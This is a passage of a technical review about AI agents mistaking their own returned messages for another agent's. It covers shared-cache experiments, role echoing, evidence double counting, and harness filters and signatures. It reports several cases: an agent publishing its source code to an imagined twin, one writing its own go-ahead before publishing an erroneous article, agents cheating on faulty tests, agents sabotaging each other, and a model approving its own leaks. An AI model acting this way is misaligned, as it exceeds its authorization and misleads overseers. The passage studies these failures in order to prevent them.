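When an agent's own message comes back to it in the user role, the style suggests that the agent wrote it, but the role suggests that someone else did. If the agent relied mainly on style, it would correctly recognise the post as its own, but if it relied mainly on the role, it would attribute the post to a person or another agent. If it gave weight to both, it might conclude that the post came from a twin, since a second copy of the agent would write in the same style and its posts would arrive in the user role.

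The true explanation, that the agent's own post has come back through the channel, fits the two cues equally well, but an agent will consider it only if it knows that its posts can return in the user role. The user role works like the missing record in the earlier calculation for Birch. A twin's posts would nearly always arrive in the user role, so if Birch assumes that its own posts hardly ever do, the role is strong evidence of a twin.

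Flux's belief in a twin fits this idea, but the case can't confirm it, because the role of the returned posts is unknown. The self-index study can't confirm it either, because its question offered only the model, the user and the system as possible authors, and not another copy of the model.

Researchers could test the idea by adding "another copy of me" as an answer option. They would take posts that a model wrote and similar posts by another model, present each in the assistant and user roles, and ask the first model who wrote them. If the conflict between style and label leads the model to believe that another copy of it wrote the posts, it should give that answer most often for its own posts in the user role. Installing the self-index on those posts should then change many of the answers to "me".

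## Experiments with linked copies and conversing agents

Most experiments in which models exchange information study the other-as-self error, where a model takes its partner's goals, words or role for its own. Flux made the opposite, self-as-other error, taking its own messages for another agent's, so the error rates in these experiments don't apply to cases like it. But in both errors, a model loses track of whose information it has, so whatever helps a model keep track of its partner's messages may also help an agent keep track of its own. One control condition also comes close to the self-as-other error.

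### Two copies that share a memory

In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) let one copy of a model read another copy's key-value cache. When a model reads a text, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the earlier keys and draws most on the values whose keys match best. Software stores the keys and values in a cache so the model doesn't have to recompute them. A second copy that receives this cache can use what the first copy read without having the text in its own context. Some multi-agent systems now exchange caches instead of messages.

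A key also encodes its token's position in the text. But the cache has no field identifying its owner, so the only clue to whose memory it is comes from the text that the first copy read.

In Xu's example, two copies called Theta and Lambda each have to choose a delivery service. On their instruction cards, Theta's priority is reliability and Lambda's is speed. Both cards also give the priority of Robin, a colleague who takes no part. Only Lambda's card lists a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Theta reads its card and picks Plan Oak, the most reliable service. Xu then links Lambda's cache to Theta and asks Theta multiple-choice questions.

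Theta answers that the surcharge is $6, which it could only have learned from Lambda's cache. But when asked what priority it was given at the start, it often answers "fastest delivery", which was Lambda's priority. When Xu doubled the strength of the link, Theta wrote that it had chosen Plan Sage, the fastest service, and gave Lambda's code word as its own. It made this error even though its original note choosing Plan Oak was still in its context.

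Xu ran 600 such episodes on each of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, varying the names and priorities. Both models gave the partner's surcharge every time. Qwen stated the partner's priority as its own in 49.3% of answers and Llama in 49.1%. Neither model did so without the link.

The link combines the two memories inside each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer:

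o = o_own + β(o_par − o_own), where β = wZ_par / (Z_own + wZ_par)

Here o_own and o_par are what the head would read from its own memory and from its partner's, and each Z measures how strongly that memory matches the current token. The experimenter sets the weight w. If both memories match equally well, the partner's memory provides half of the result at w = 1 and two thirds at w = 2. Most systems that join caches use the equivalent of w = 1, and so do the experiments here unless stated otherwise. At w = 2, Qwen claimed the partner's priority in 95.8% of answers and Llama in 85.1%.

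### Why the error rate was about half

The models' answers seem not to have depended on which copy had which priority. Suppose Theta's priority is reliability and Lambda's is speed, and Theta wrongly claims speed in 70% of its answers. If Theta simply favors speed as an answer, then after the two copies swap priorities it should wrongly claim reliability in the other 30%, and the two error rates would add up to 100%. They would add up to less if Theta favored its own priority at all. In the experiment, they added up to 99% in Qwen and 98% in Llama.

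Naming the owner in the cached text made little difference. Lambda's card already named Lambda, and Xu also tried a third-person version that called the priority "Participant Lambda's". Qwen's error rate was 47.8% with this version and 52.3% with the ordinary one.

The models also confused facts about someone other than themselves. When the two cards gave Robin different priorities, both models chose the version on the partner's card about half the time. So mistaking the partner's priority for their own was one result of a more general failure to keep the two memories apart.

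Up to this point, Lambda's cache had the same token positions as Theta's. Xu then moved it to the positions just before Theta's first token, as some existing systems do, without changing its content. Qwen's error rate fell to 5.0%, but Llama's fell only to 43.4%. Llama's answers also became inconsistent. It often said it had been given the partner's priority, but when asked which priority it was using now, it mostly named its own. It named the partner's in only 5.8% of answers, down from 49.5%.

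Even Qwen didn't get better at tracking ownership. When asked for Lambda's priority, it was right in 12.8% of answers after the move, down from 17.3% before, and usually named Robin's instead. Each model gave both its own priority and its partner's correctly in only about one episode in nine. The move made Qwen less likely to answer any question with Lambda's priority, which improved its answers about itself.

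### Messages with and without a name

Ordinary text caused far fewer errors than a cache. In separate episodes, the partner wrote a short reflection on its choice, and Xu added it to the receiver's context after the receiver's own card. The table gives the share of answers in which the receiver claimed the partner's priority as its own:

| What the receiver got from its partner | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
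|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Cache at the receiver's own positions | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache in front of the receiver's context | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Text message without a name | 14.6% | 0% |
| Text message signed with the partner's name | 0% | 0% |

When the message was signed, the models also usually attributed the priority correctly to the partner (Qwen in 95.2% of answers and Llama in 86.6%).

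The signature can't be the whole explanation, because Llama made no errors without it. The message also differed from the cache in that it came after the receiver's card, was text, and contained only a short reflection instead of everything the partner had read. Xu didn't test these differences separately.

An unsigned message still had a large effect on what the models were trying to do. When asked which priority they were using now, Qwen named the partner's in 43% of answers and Llama in 42%. Adopting a partner's priority isn't necessarily an error, since an agent can reasonably change its mind after reading a colleague's argument, but these models had a fixed assignment. Most of the time, they could still report it correctly. An agent in a shared channel could likewise remember its instructions but follow someone else's priority.

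Labelling a message's source may do little to stop a model from following it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), models received a draft with a wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly on their own. GPT-4o mini switched to the wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no stated source. Without a draft, it answered incorrectly in 1.6% of cases. Each condition had only 64 questions, so the experiment could have missed small differences between the labels.

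Agents can also present someone else's idea as their own. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from a user and found that they used phrases such as "I think" more than twice as often when they put forward the suggestion. The agents may have forgotten where the idea came from, but people also write "I think" about advice they have knowingly accepted.

Names were more effective when agents had to tell who owned something. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose memory contained another user's login details. In one set of 35 tasks, a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model each acted on the other user's details in 17 runs when nothing in the memory named their owner. Across all follow-up conditions in which the sentence containing the details named their owner, agents misused them in none of 720 runs.

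Naming only the other user's entries worked as well as naming everyone's, but a few cases of misuse remained when only the requesting user's entries were named. The experiment involved stored credentials rather than posts. If the same holds for posts in a channel, marking an agent's own posts might not be enough to stop it from claiming other agents' posts.

### A copy of its own memory

Xu also tested whether the errors came from the partner's information or just from linking a second memory. As a control, the partner's copy of the model read the receiver's card instead of its own, so the linked cache contained nothing the receiver didn't already have. Xu told the receiver that some runs inserted another participant's memory into its own, and asked whether this was one of them.

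At double strength, Qwen answered yes in 96.1% of cases when the link contained the partner's memory, 93.9% when it contained a copy of Qwen's own, and 1.1% when there was no link. Llama answered yes less often, in 39.2% of cases for the partner's memory and 30.8% for a copy of its own. The confidence of the answers was hardly more useful for telling the two apart. For a pair of runs, one with each kind of memory, picking the more confident yes identified the partner's memory only 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

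This is the closest laboratory parallel to the Flux case. Qwen could detect that something had been added, but it attributed its own information to someone else almost as readily as it recognised foreign information.

However, the question encouraged that answer by mentioning another participant's memory and giving the model no way to answer "a copy of my own". When Xu asked Qwen to describe anything unusual about its thinking, only three of 1,200 descriptions mentioned another participant. Flux came up with its twin without such prompting, as far as the published account shows. A separate run of the model had produced the copied memory, so "another participant's" was wrong about the content but arguably not about its source.

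Llama came even closer to a self-as-other error on a different question. With a copy of its own memory linked at double strength, it named its own priority as the partner's in 57.3% of answers, up from 4.3% without the link. Qwen did so in 11.0% of answers with the copy. Neither memory contained the partner's priority, so Llama had to guess, and having its own priority available twice apparently made that a more likely guess. This may be relevant to an agent that has both its original turn and the returned copy in its context, although two copies of a text in a context differ from two linked caches.

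### Agents that take over their partner's role

Agents that exchange only text can start playing each other's roles. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts, one as the customer and the other as the seller. In one conversation, the hotel's agent confirmed a room for a Mr. Smith. The customer's agent then confirmed the same booking back to the hotel and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another, an agent that was supposed to buy lithium-ion cells made a formal offer to sell 100,000 of them.

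The researchers call it echoing when an agent takes on its partner's role. They tested 22 customer models or settings against three sellers, for a total of 66 configurations, in more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged whether either agent had echoed, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91% of 150 sampled conversations.

Echoing rates varied widely between models. Depending on the type of deal, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations, GPT-4o in 17% to 58%, GPT-4.1 in 5% to 13%, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. The two Llama 3.1 models averaged 9.1% and 11.5%. All of these models are now old. The completion rate did not reveal the problem, since 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal and the researchers looked for echoing only among those.

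Reasoning before answering reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no further difference. Explicitly instructing models to represent only the customer's interests didn't eliminate echoing either.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that attention to the original role may decay as a conversation gets longer. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so echoing often began near the end, when a booking is usually ready to confirm. A model trained as a helpful assistant has probably seen many confirmations written by sellers and few by customers, which would also help explain why customer agents echoed more than sellers did. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 don't fit this pattern, since their few cases tended to begin around the third or fourth turn.

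An agent that echoes its partner may know exactly who wrote each message and still fall back into the role it was trained for. Echoing is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent believes about authorship than its answers to Xu's direct questions.

The most successful remedy was to make each agent fill in a field describing its role whenever it sent a message. This reduced echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers left out the Gemini models, including the one with the highest echoing rate, for technical reasons, so the 9% can't be compared directly with the averages above.

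Another attempt backfired. Every few turns, the harness added a reminder of the agent's identity to one of the agent's own earlier messages. In one conversation, a customer agent kept writing like hotel staff and ended its message with a copy of the reminder, imitating the text that the harness had inserted under its name.

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) changed the labels on the conversation history. In their standard set-up, agents shared a transcript with ordinary chat roles. These roles may not match an agent's point of view, so the agent playing the client could see its partner's messages labelled as its own. In the new version, the harness relabelled every message for each agent as that agent's own or its partner's.

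Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of the standard conversations they sampled, depending on the pair of models, and in none of the relabelled ones. An automated judge flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the true rate may not be zero. Even so, the results are good evidence that labels from the agent's point of view can prevent role confusion. Such labels evidently aren't always enough, because agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment drifted even though the harness kept their own messages in the assistant role.

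Models also have little independent knowledge they could use to correct a wrong label. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents were given a false label for their model family. When asked which family they belonged to, they repeated the false label in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%. With no label, they were right 35% of the time.

### The missing experiment

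No published study appears to have returned an agent's own posts to it under different labels and counted how often it mistook them for someone else's. Several studies have done part of this. Li and colleagues changed the role label on messages and asked models who had written them, but the models hadn't written any of the messages. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) returned models' own work to them and compared texts presented as the model's own with texts presented as another's, but it measured how the models rated the work, not whether they could identify who had produced it.

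*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) uses a setup closer to a shared channel. In one condition, each agent sees both its own last signal and its partner's, without being told which is which. The researchers alter one signal at a time to see which affects the agent's behaviour. But they trained these agents from scratch to exchange single tokens, so the results may not apply to language models that already have a style and a chat format.

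The word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues did count how often models attributed their own words to the user. Without feedback, most of the models couldn't distinguish their own words from the user's after a delay and tended to answer that the user had supplied them. One version of Gemma 3 attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. Corrective feedback made the models better at identifying their own words but worse at identifying the user's, with an average of about 57% for both. If an experiment tested only an agent's own posts, its results therefore wouldn't show whether the agent could recognise authorship or just tended to give one answer.

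The missing experiment would need a real second instance of the agent, a twin. The agent would post in a channel and later read either its own post or a similar one by its twin. The harness would present the post in the assistant role, with a display name, with a bare ID or without a label. In half the runs, the agent's context would still include its record of what it had sent. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. The researchers would first watch what the agent did, for example whether it wrote to the twin or left a job to it, and only then ask it who had written the post, because the question could make it think about authorship.

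If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, so 300 runs without an error in one condition would be good evidence that the rate there is below about 1%. Testing all 16 conditions this way would take 4,800 runs per model, which is feasible if the exchanges are short. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take ten times as many runs. Even then, a busy agent that reads its own posts thousands of times could still make the error occasionally.

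## How mistaken authorship changes what an agent does

Who wrote a message often determines what an agent should do with it. An agent can act on a user's approval but not on its own suggestion, and a colleague's report can confirm a guess in a way that its own earlier report can't. If it gets the author wrong, it may do something that would be sensible if it had been right. There are four main paths from the mistake to a bad act:

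| Path | What the agent takes its own message for | What it may do | Evidence from deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A message from a copy of itself | Reveal code or files | One case, Flux |
| Permission | The user's approval | Do something nobody approved | Several cases in coding agents |
| False agreement | A second opinion | Become too confident and skip a check | None, inferred from experiments |
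| Self-reply loop | A message that needs an answer | Keep posting and use up resources | A few minutes in Flux's case, longer loops inferred |

An agent may also do too little, as OpenAI's models did in the number-guessing game when they gave up the setter's part.

An example that seems to come from a peer can change what an agent does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it was a teammate's. But Vaid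 told the agents whose attempt it was, so the experiment didn't test what agents do when they mistake who wrote a message.

### Trusting a supposed copy

For an agent to disclose something because it trusts a copy, it must believe the copy exists and trust it more than it would trust a stranger. The only known case of disclosure to a supposed copy is Flux, which published its source code to compare with an imaginary twin. This doesn't show that Flux trusted the twin more than a stranger, because it may only have been testing whether the twin was a copy.

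Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models treat copies of themselves differently. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without information about the other player, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%.

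Six models, including a close relative of the one behind Flux, went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of games, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

This cooperation looks more like prediction than trust. In their written reasoning, the models mostly tried to maximise their own payoff, and many argued that a similar player would make the same choice as they did. That is a reason to cooperate in this game, but not obviously to share a secret. Kundu and colleagues also found that models tended to rate another model as highly similar to themselves after reading its reasoning. An agent that mistakes its own posts for another agent's would have even more reason to rate that agent as similar.

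Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, gave four models the same false belief that Flux had, that they were dealing with a copy of themselves. The models were told they were playing against themselves in a game about contributing to a shared pot, but the opponent was a different model. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less, out of 10, when they thought they faced themselves than when they thought they faced "another AI agent". With selfish instructions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often contributed more when they thought they faced themselves. Most of the differences shrank to less than one point when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating them every round.

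Sharing a model doesn't prevent conflict either. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, so their tasks were incompatible. The instances didn't know about each other at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

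The link between trust and disclosure is better supported. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that agents set to trust each other more disclosed more than their task required, though some leaked information even at low trust. The experiment set the trust level directly, so the agents' trust didn't come from a belief that they were copies of each other.

An agent might also disclose the contents of its files to a copy, even without trusting it, because a copy with the same files would already know them. This reasoning is sound if the copy exists and nobody else can read the channel, but neither was true for Flux.

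### Approval that nobody gave

If an agent mistakes its own proposal for the user's words, it treats the same text as authorisation. This effect has the most direct evidence. For example, Dwyer's agent wrote its own go-ahead and then published an article with known errors.

Even these cases don't prove that the false approval caused the action. The agent might have published the article anyway and produced the approval as part of doing so. Rerunning such a session with and without the invented line would show how much the approval mattered.

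Models seem to give extra weight to what users tell them. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues tested whether models relied more on information from the user's turns or from their own. Open-weight models trained to follow instructions relied significantly more on the user's turns, while commercial models varied. The study tested how models weigh information, not how they judge permission, but an agent with the same bias would give its own words more weight if it mistook them for the user's.

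A false approval is also harder to catch than a false fact. When Chen and colleagues repeated a wrong step from a model's reasoning in a message with an outside role, the models adopted it at most 3.3% of the time. Many of those steps were arithmetic, such as 5 × 16 = 96. A model can check arithmetic itself, but it can't tell from the words "go ahead" whether the user wrote them. The models' resistance to wrong arithmetic disappeared when the researchers told them to trust the claim without checking it.

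### One guess, three sources

Suppose an agent called Birch has to find out why a backup failed. It guesses that the disk is full and posts this in the channel. Birch later sees the post twice, in the channel's history labelled only with an ID and in a summary as "the disk appears to be full". It takes the first for a colleague's view and the second for the team's finding, so with its own guess it counts three sources.

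Say that Birch started with even odds that the disk was full, and that each independent source is right 70% of the time. One source makes the probability 70%. Three that agree make it

P = 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

If Birch's rule is to delete old backups only when it is at least 90% sure that the disk is full, it will now delete them. But it has learned nothing since its first guess, so it should still be only 70% sure, and it should have checked the disk.

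Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, but as only one if they are exact copies. An agent's own message returned to it is a copy, so it should add no evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on three reports from each of two sources. When the reports were copies, an instruction to count each source once brought Claude Haiku 5.5's answers closer to the correct probabilities. The model evidently hadn't discounted the copies properly without that instruction, even though the prompt described how the reports were related.

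Copies can have a much larger effect when a model has nothing else to go on. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, and supplied news reports that supported them. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims:

| Reports supplied | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
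|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

For the two smaller models, Llama and phi4, it mattered a lot whether the copies seemed to come from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't accept significantly more claims when it saw exact copies, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Birch's guess has both features, because it comes back under two labels and the summary has reworded it.

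Telling a model that the reports share a source doesn't always help. A note that all the copies came from one story reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero, but made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where models gave too much credit to several papers about the same trial even though they could recognise that the papers were related.

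The experiment closest to Birch's situation fed a model's own judgement back to it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question from a set of reports. They then added reports that quoted the model's previous estimate, and stated that these contained no new evidence. After eight such reports, the models' estimates had moved by an average of 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into about 73% or 75%. This average counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show that the models always became more confident. Further training on how to treat repeated evidence reduced the average movement to about 0.1.

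None of these models mistook its own post for another agent's, so false agreement remains an inference. But labeling an answer as a peer's can be enough to give it more weight. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of a model debate questions, showing each copy its own last answer and one peer's. When the two differed, the copies usually took the peer's answer more often than they kept their own. For Qwen2.5-32B on a general knowledge test, the gap was 61 percentage points, and it fell to 2 when the researchers removed the labels "self" and "peer".

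### Stricter with the same text

A self-as-other error could also help, because models often judge text more strictly when it isn't in their own turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* asked 10 models to rate code and other actions. In one condition, the action was in the model's own turn, as something it had just done, and in the other, the same action was in a user message in a new conversation.

GPT-5 rated its own code patches, some working and some broken. When it rated them in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. This fell to 92% when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in the same turn, mainly because GPT-5 gave the broken patches higher ratings.

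The effect on safety judgements could be larger. In one test, models that had written insecure code after following malicious comments hidden in a project were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared in their own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

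When the code was in a user message, telling a model that it or another model had written the code typically changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The leniency was strongest when the model's own code was in its own turn, and in most tests it weakened or disappeared when the code in that turn came from someone else. An agent might therefore judge a returned post strictly even if a sender label correctly marks the post as its own.

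Error correction shows a similar pattern. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then measured how often the model still reached the right result. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake)

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot over 14 open-weight models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could correct most of these errors but usually didn't try. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which rarely show an assistant correcting itself.

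*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes deliberately using the difference by having a model review its work in a new session, where the work looks like someone else's.

### Criticism or agreement?

An agent that mistakes its own message for another agent's could become more critical of its claim or more confident in it, probably depending on the task. If it is reviewing a calculation, it can find an error by working through the steps, and seeing the text as someone else's may help. If it is checking whether anyone else thinks the disk is full, it may count its own post as independent agreement.

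The benefit is probably smaller than the blind-spot figures suggest, because those mistakes were planted. When Tsui instead showed models mistakes they had really made and missed, presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model's own mistake looked right to it when it wrote it, and will often look right again. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models adopt another source's errors more often when they already find the wrong answer plausible. A model is very likely to find its own guess plausible when it comes back as another agent's.

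More criticism also doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. The models Chen and colleagues tested had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so changing the role mostly led them to point out the mistake and didn't improve their final answers.

If the agent has changed its mind since it wrote the post, its old view looks like a colleague's disagreement, and it may give that too much weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models reacted too strongly to advice against their answer, compared with advice that supported it. It also found that Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. An agent that doesn't recognise its earlier answer may lose this attachment to it, yet return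 to it because it looks like a colleague's advice.

If an agent still holds the view in its earlier message and can't easily check it, the more likely result seems to be false agreement, in which the agent takes that message as another agent's support for its view. An experiment could test this by showing models real mistakes they have made, labeled as either their own or another agent's, and measuring their accuracy and confidence.

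### Answering itself

A self-reply loop requires a harness that runs the agent when its own post arrives, and an agent that treats the post as needing a reply. Judging by Ash's description, Flux seems to have been in one for about six minutes. Cursor's users had a costlier loop, but in that case the editor kept prompting the model to continue. No published case shows an agent's own posts keeping it running for hours.

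Agents can also waste resources quickly by competing with each other, even when they aren't answering their own messages. When Anthropic had agents share a job queue with limited capacity, the agents made 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

How long a loop lasts depends on q, the average number of further posts that each post triggers. If q stays constant and below 1, one post leads to an average total of

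1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

posts. That is 10 posts if q is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. An agent that answers every post once has a q of 1 and never stops by itself. If two sessions share an account and both answer everything, q is 2 and the number of new posts doubles each round.

When an agent answers itself, the number of tokens it reads rises faster than the number of posts, because the model rereads the conversation each time. If each post is 200 tokens, an agent that answers itself 100 times writes 20,000 tokens but reads about a million.

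By this formula, even unreliable self-recognition would soon end a loop. If an agent that otherwise answers everything recognises half of its own posts and ignores them, q falls to 0.5 and the average total is only two posts. But a single unrecognised post can be enough to cause a disclosure or an unapproved action. The formula also underestimates the length of a loop if one mistake makes the next more likely. Each answer adds to what looks like a conversation with someone else, so an agent that has replied to itself ten times may be less likely to recognise the eleventh post as its own.

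## How to detect and prevent the error

The best place to prevent the error is the harness, because it handles every message the agent sends and receives, while the model has only its context. Some measures withhold an agent's own posts from it, and others label them more clearly. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures on messages returned to their sender, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

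### Dropping the agent's own posts

The simplest measure is to discard every event that comes from the agent's own account. Slack's Bolt, a toolkit for building Slack apps, compares the user ID and bot ID on each event with the app's own and drops the event if either matches. It checks both because some messages carry a bot ID but no user ID. The filter still lets through notices that someone has joined or left a channel. It is on by default, but developers can turn it off.

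Email agents need the same filter. Nylas, a company that provides email accounts for agents, warns in its guide *Prevent duplicate and conflicting agent replies* that outgoing mail triggers the same kind of event as incoming mail. An agent without a filter can therefore answer its own reply.

The harness has to do this filtering, because an agent may not manage it just by deciding to. Shapira and colleagues report that the agent Ash, which had no way to mute the channel, announced over a dozen times that it was done responding but answered again each time someone new addressed it.

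An account filter takes little effort to add and stops the most direct kind of self-reply loop, but it only controls which posts start a new turn. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* explains that messages from bots can remain visible as context even when they don't trigger a turn. The agent can also see a filtered post later, in a summary or through a tool that reads the channel's history. If Flux read its posts in one of these ways, the filter wouldn't have helped.

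The filter can also hide messages the agent needs. When an agent shares its owner's WhatsApp number, dropping everything from that account would also drop the owner's instructions. OpenClaw has a self-chat mode for this setup. In this mode, the agent ignores ordinary mentions and responds only to text patterns the owner has chosen.

An account filter also hides messages from another copy of the agent that shares the account. On Discord, OpenClaw runs an agent's direct chats in one session and each server channel in another, all under one bot account. If one session posts in another's channel that it will delete the old backups, the filter keeps that post from starting a turn in the other session, which may then do the same job.

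Microsoft's Agent Framework avoids this problem in its group chats. A program called the orchestrator sends each reply to every agent except the one that wrote it. It excludes only that agent, so another agent using the same account would still receive the message. This only works for messages that pass through the orchestrator, and ordinary Discord posts don't.

A limit on how often an agent can post is a useful backstop. OpenClaw allows two bots to exchange 20 messages in 60 seconds, then blocks the pair for a minute if they exceed that. A pair that exchanged 15 messages a minute would never reach the limit but would produce 21,600 messages a day. The limit also doesn't cover an agent that answers itself, since that isn't a pair. The code in the Nylas guide is stricter. After an agent has sent three messages in a thread within five minutes, the code refuses to send another and alerts a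 person. This would stop a self-reply loop quickly, but it would also interrupt some legitimate conversations.

### Accounts, names and instance IDs

If an agent's posts do reach it, it needs to know which account is its own. The harness can put this in the standing instructions, along with a warning that the agent's posts may come back:

> You post on Discord as Birch, account 9038. Your own earlier posts may appear among the incoming messages.

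Either sentence might have helped Flux, depending on whether it didn't know its ID or didn't expect to see its own posts again. Together they add a few dozen tokens to each step. The only evidence for them comes from cases like Ash's, where an agent used an ID correctly when it had something to compare it with.

A sender's permanent ID number matters more than their name, because people can change names. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 35 security advisories about the layer that connects OpenClaw to messaging platforms. In 13 of them, the harness decided whom to trust using sender details that users could change. Another 10 involved failures to check that incoming requests were authentic. Without a working check, even a permanent ID is weak evidence of who sent a message.

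OpenClaw has shown agents such IDs, but for a different purpose. According to its *docs(channels): modernize discord docs page*, lines from server channels include the author's tag and ID so that the agent can easily mention people in its replies. The agent can do this without knowing which ID is its own.

Separate instances also need separate IDs. If several developers run agents under one name on LiveKit, a platform for voice agents, the service treats the agents as interchangeable, and a test call may reach a colleague's laptop (Wilson, 2026, *Avoiding crosstalk when multiple developers share a LiveKit project*). Wilson fixes this by adding each developer's name to the agent's name, which takes one environment variable.

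In production, however, Wilson recommends giving every instance the same name so that the service can spread calls among them. The shared name then can't be used to tell which instance did a piece of work. To make this possible, an operator can keep the common name for incoming work and attach a unique instance ID to everything an instance sends.

Giving each instance its own account would be stronger, because the platform would then show the instances as different senders. Nylas recommends a separate email account for each agent. In the earlier calculation for Birch, separate accounts reduced the probability of a twin from 72% to about 3%. But someone has to create and secure each account, which is hardly practical for instances that last a few minutes.

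Claude Code distinguishes instances without separate accounts. According to Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging*, a message from another session normally arrives with the sender's name and a reply address. A user can also run a command that lists the sessions Claude can reach, usually with the current session's name on the first line. Some messages between machines lack a reply address, so the receiving model may have only a name to identify the sender.

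### Signing messages

A signature keeps the author's name with the text when other labels disappear. In Xu's experiment, neither model claimed the priority in a signed message as its own. Signatures add a little clutter to the channel, and they only help if the agent knows its own name. If another instance has the same name, the signature must also include the instance ID.

Some interfaces leave developers little choice but to put the name in the text. Ignatiev points out in *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API* that OpenAI's newer interface dropped a field that had identified the speaker of each message. A reply on the same forum suggests starting the message with the name, but warns that the model won't fully rely on it because the user could have typed it. Anyone can indeed type "[Birch]" at the start of a message, and the agent can also imitate a signature, as Shekkizhar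 and colleagues' customer agent did with the reminder of its role. A harness that adds names should therefore remove or escape anything in incoming text that looks like one.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to forge. The harness computes a code from the message, the instance ID and a secret key, then checks the code when the message comes back. If the code also covers the channel and a message number, a copy pasted elsewhere won't pass as a new message.

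Anthropic uses a related check in Claude Code, where a script started by a session can post a message back to that session. To decide whether to deliver the message without asking the user, the harness tries to confirm that the script belongs to the session, using either the operating system's record of running processes or a secret token.

Such checks only show the harness where a message came from. Xu notes that tying a shared cache to its sender likewise lets the system, but not the model reading the cache, identify the sender. The harness still has to put the result in the model's context as a label.

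### Using the assistant role

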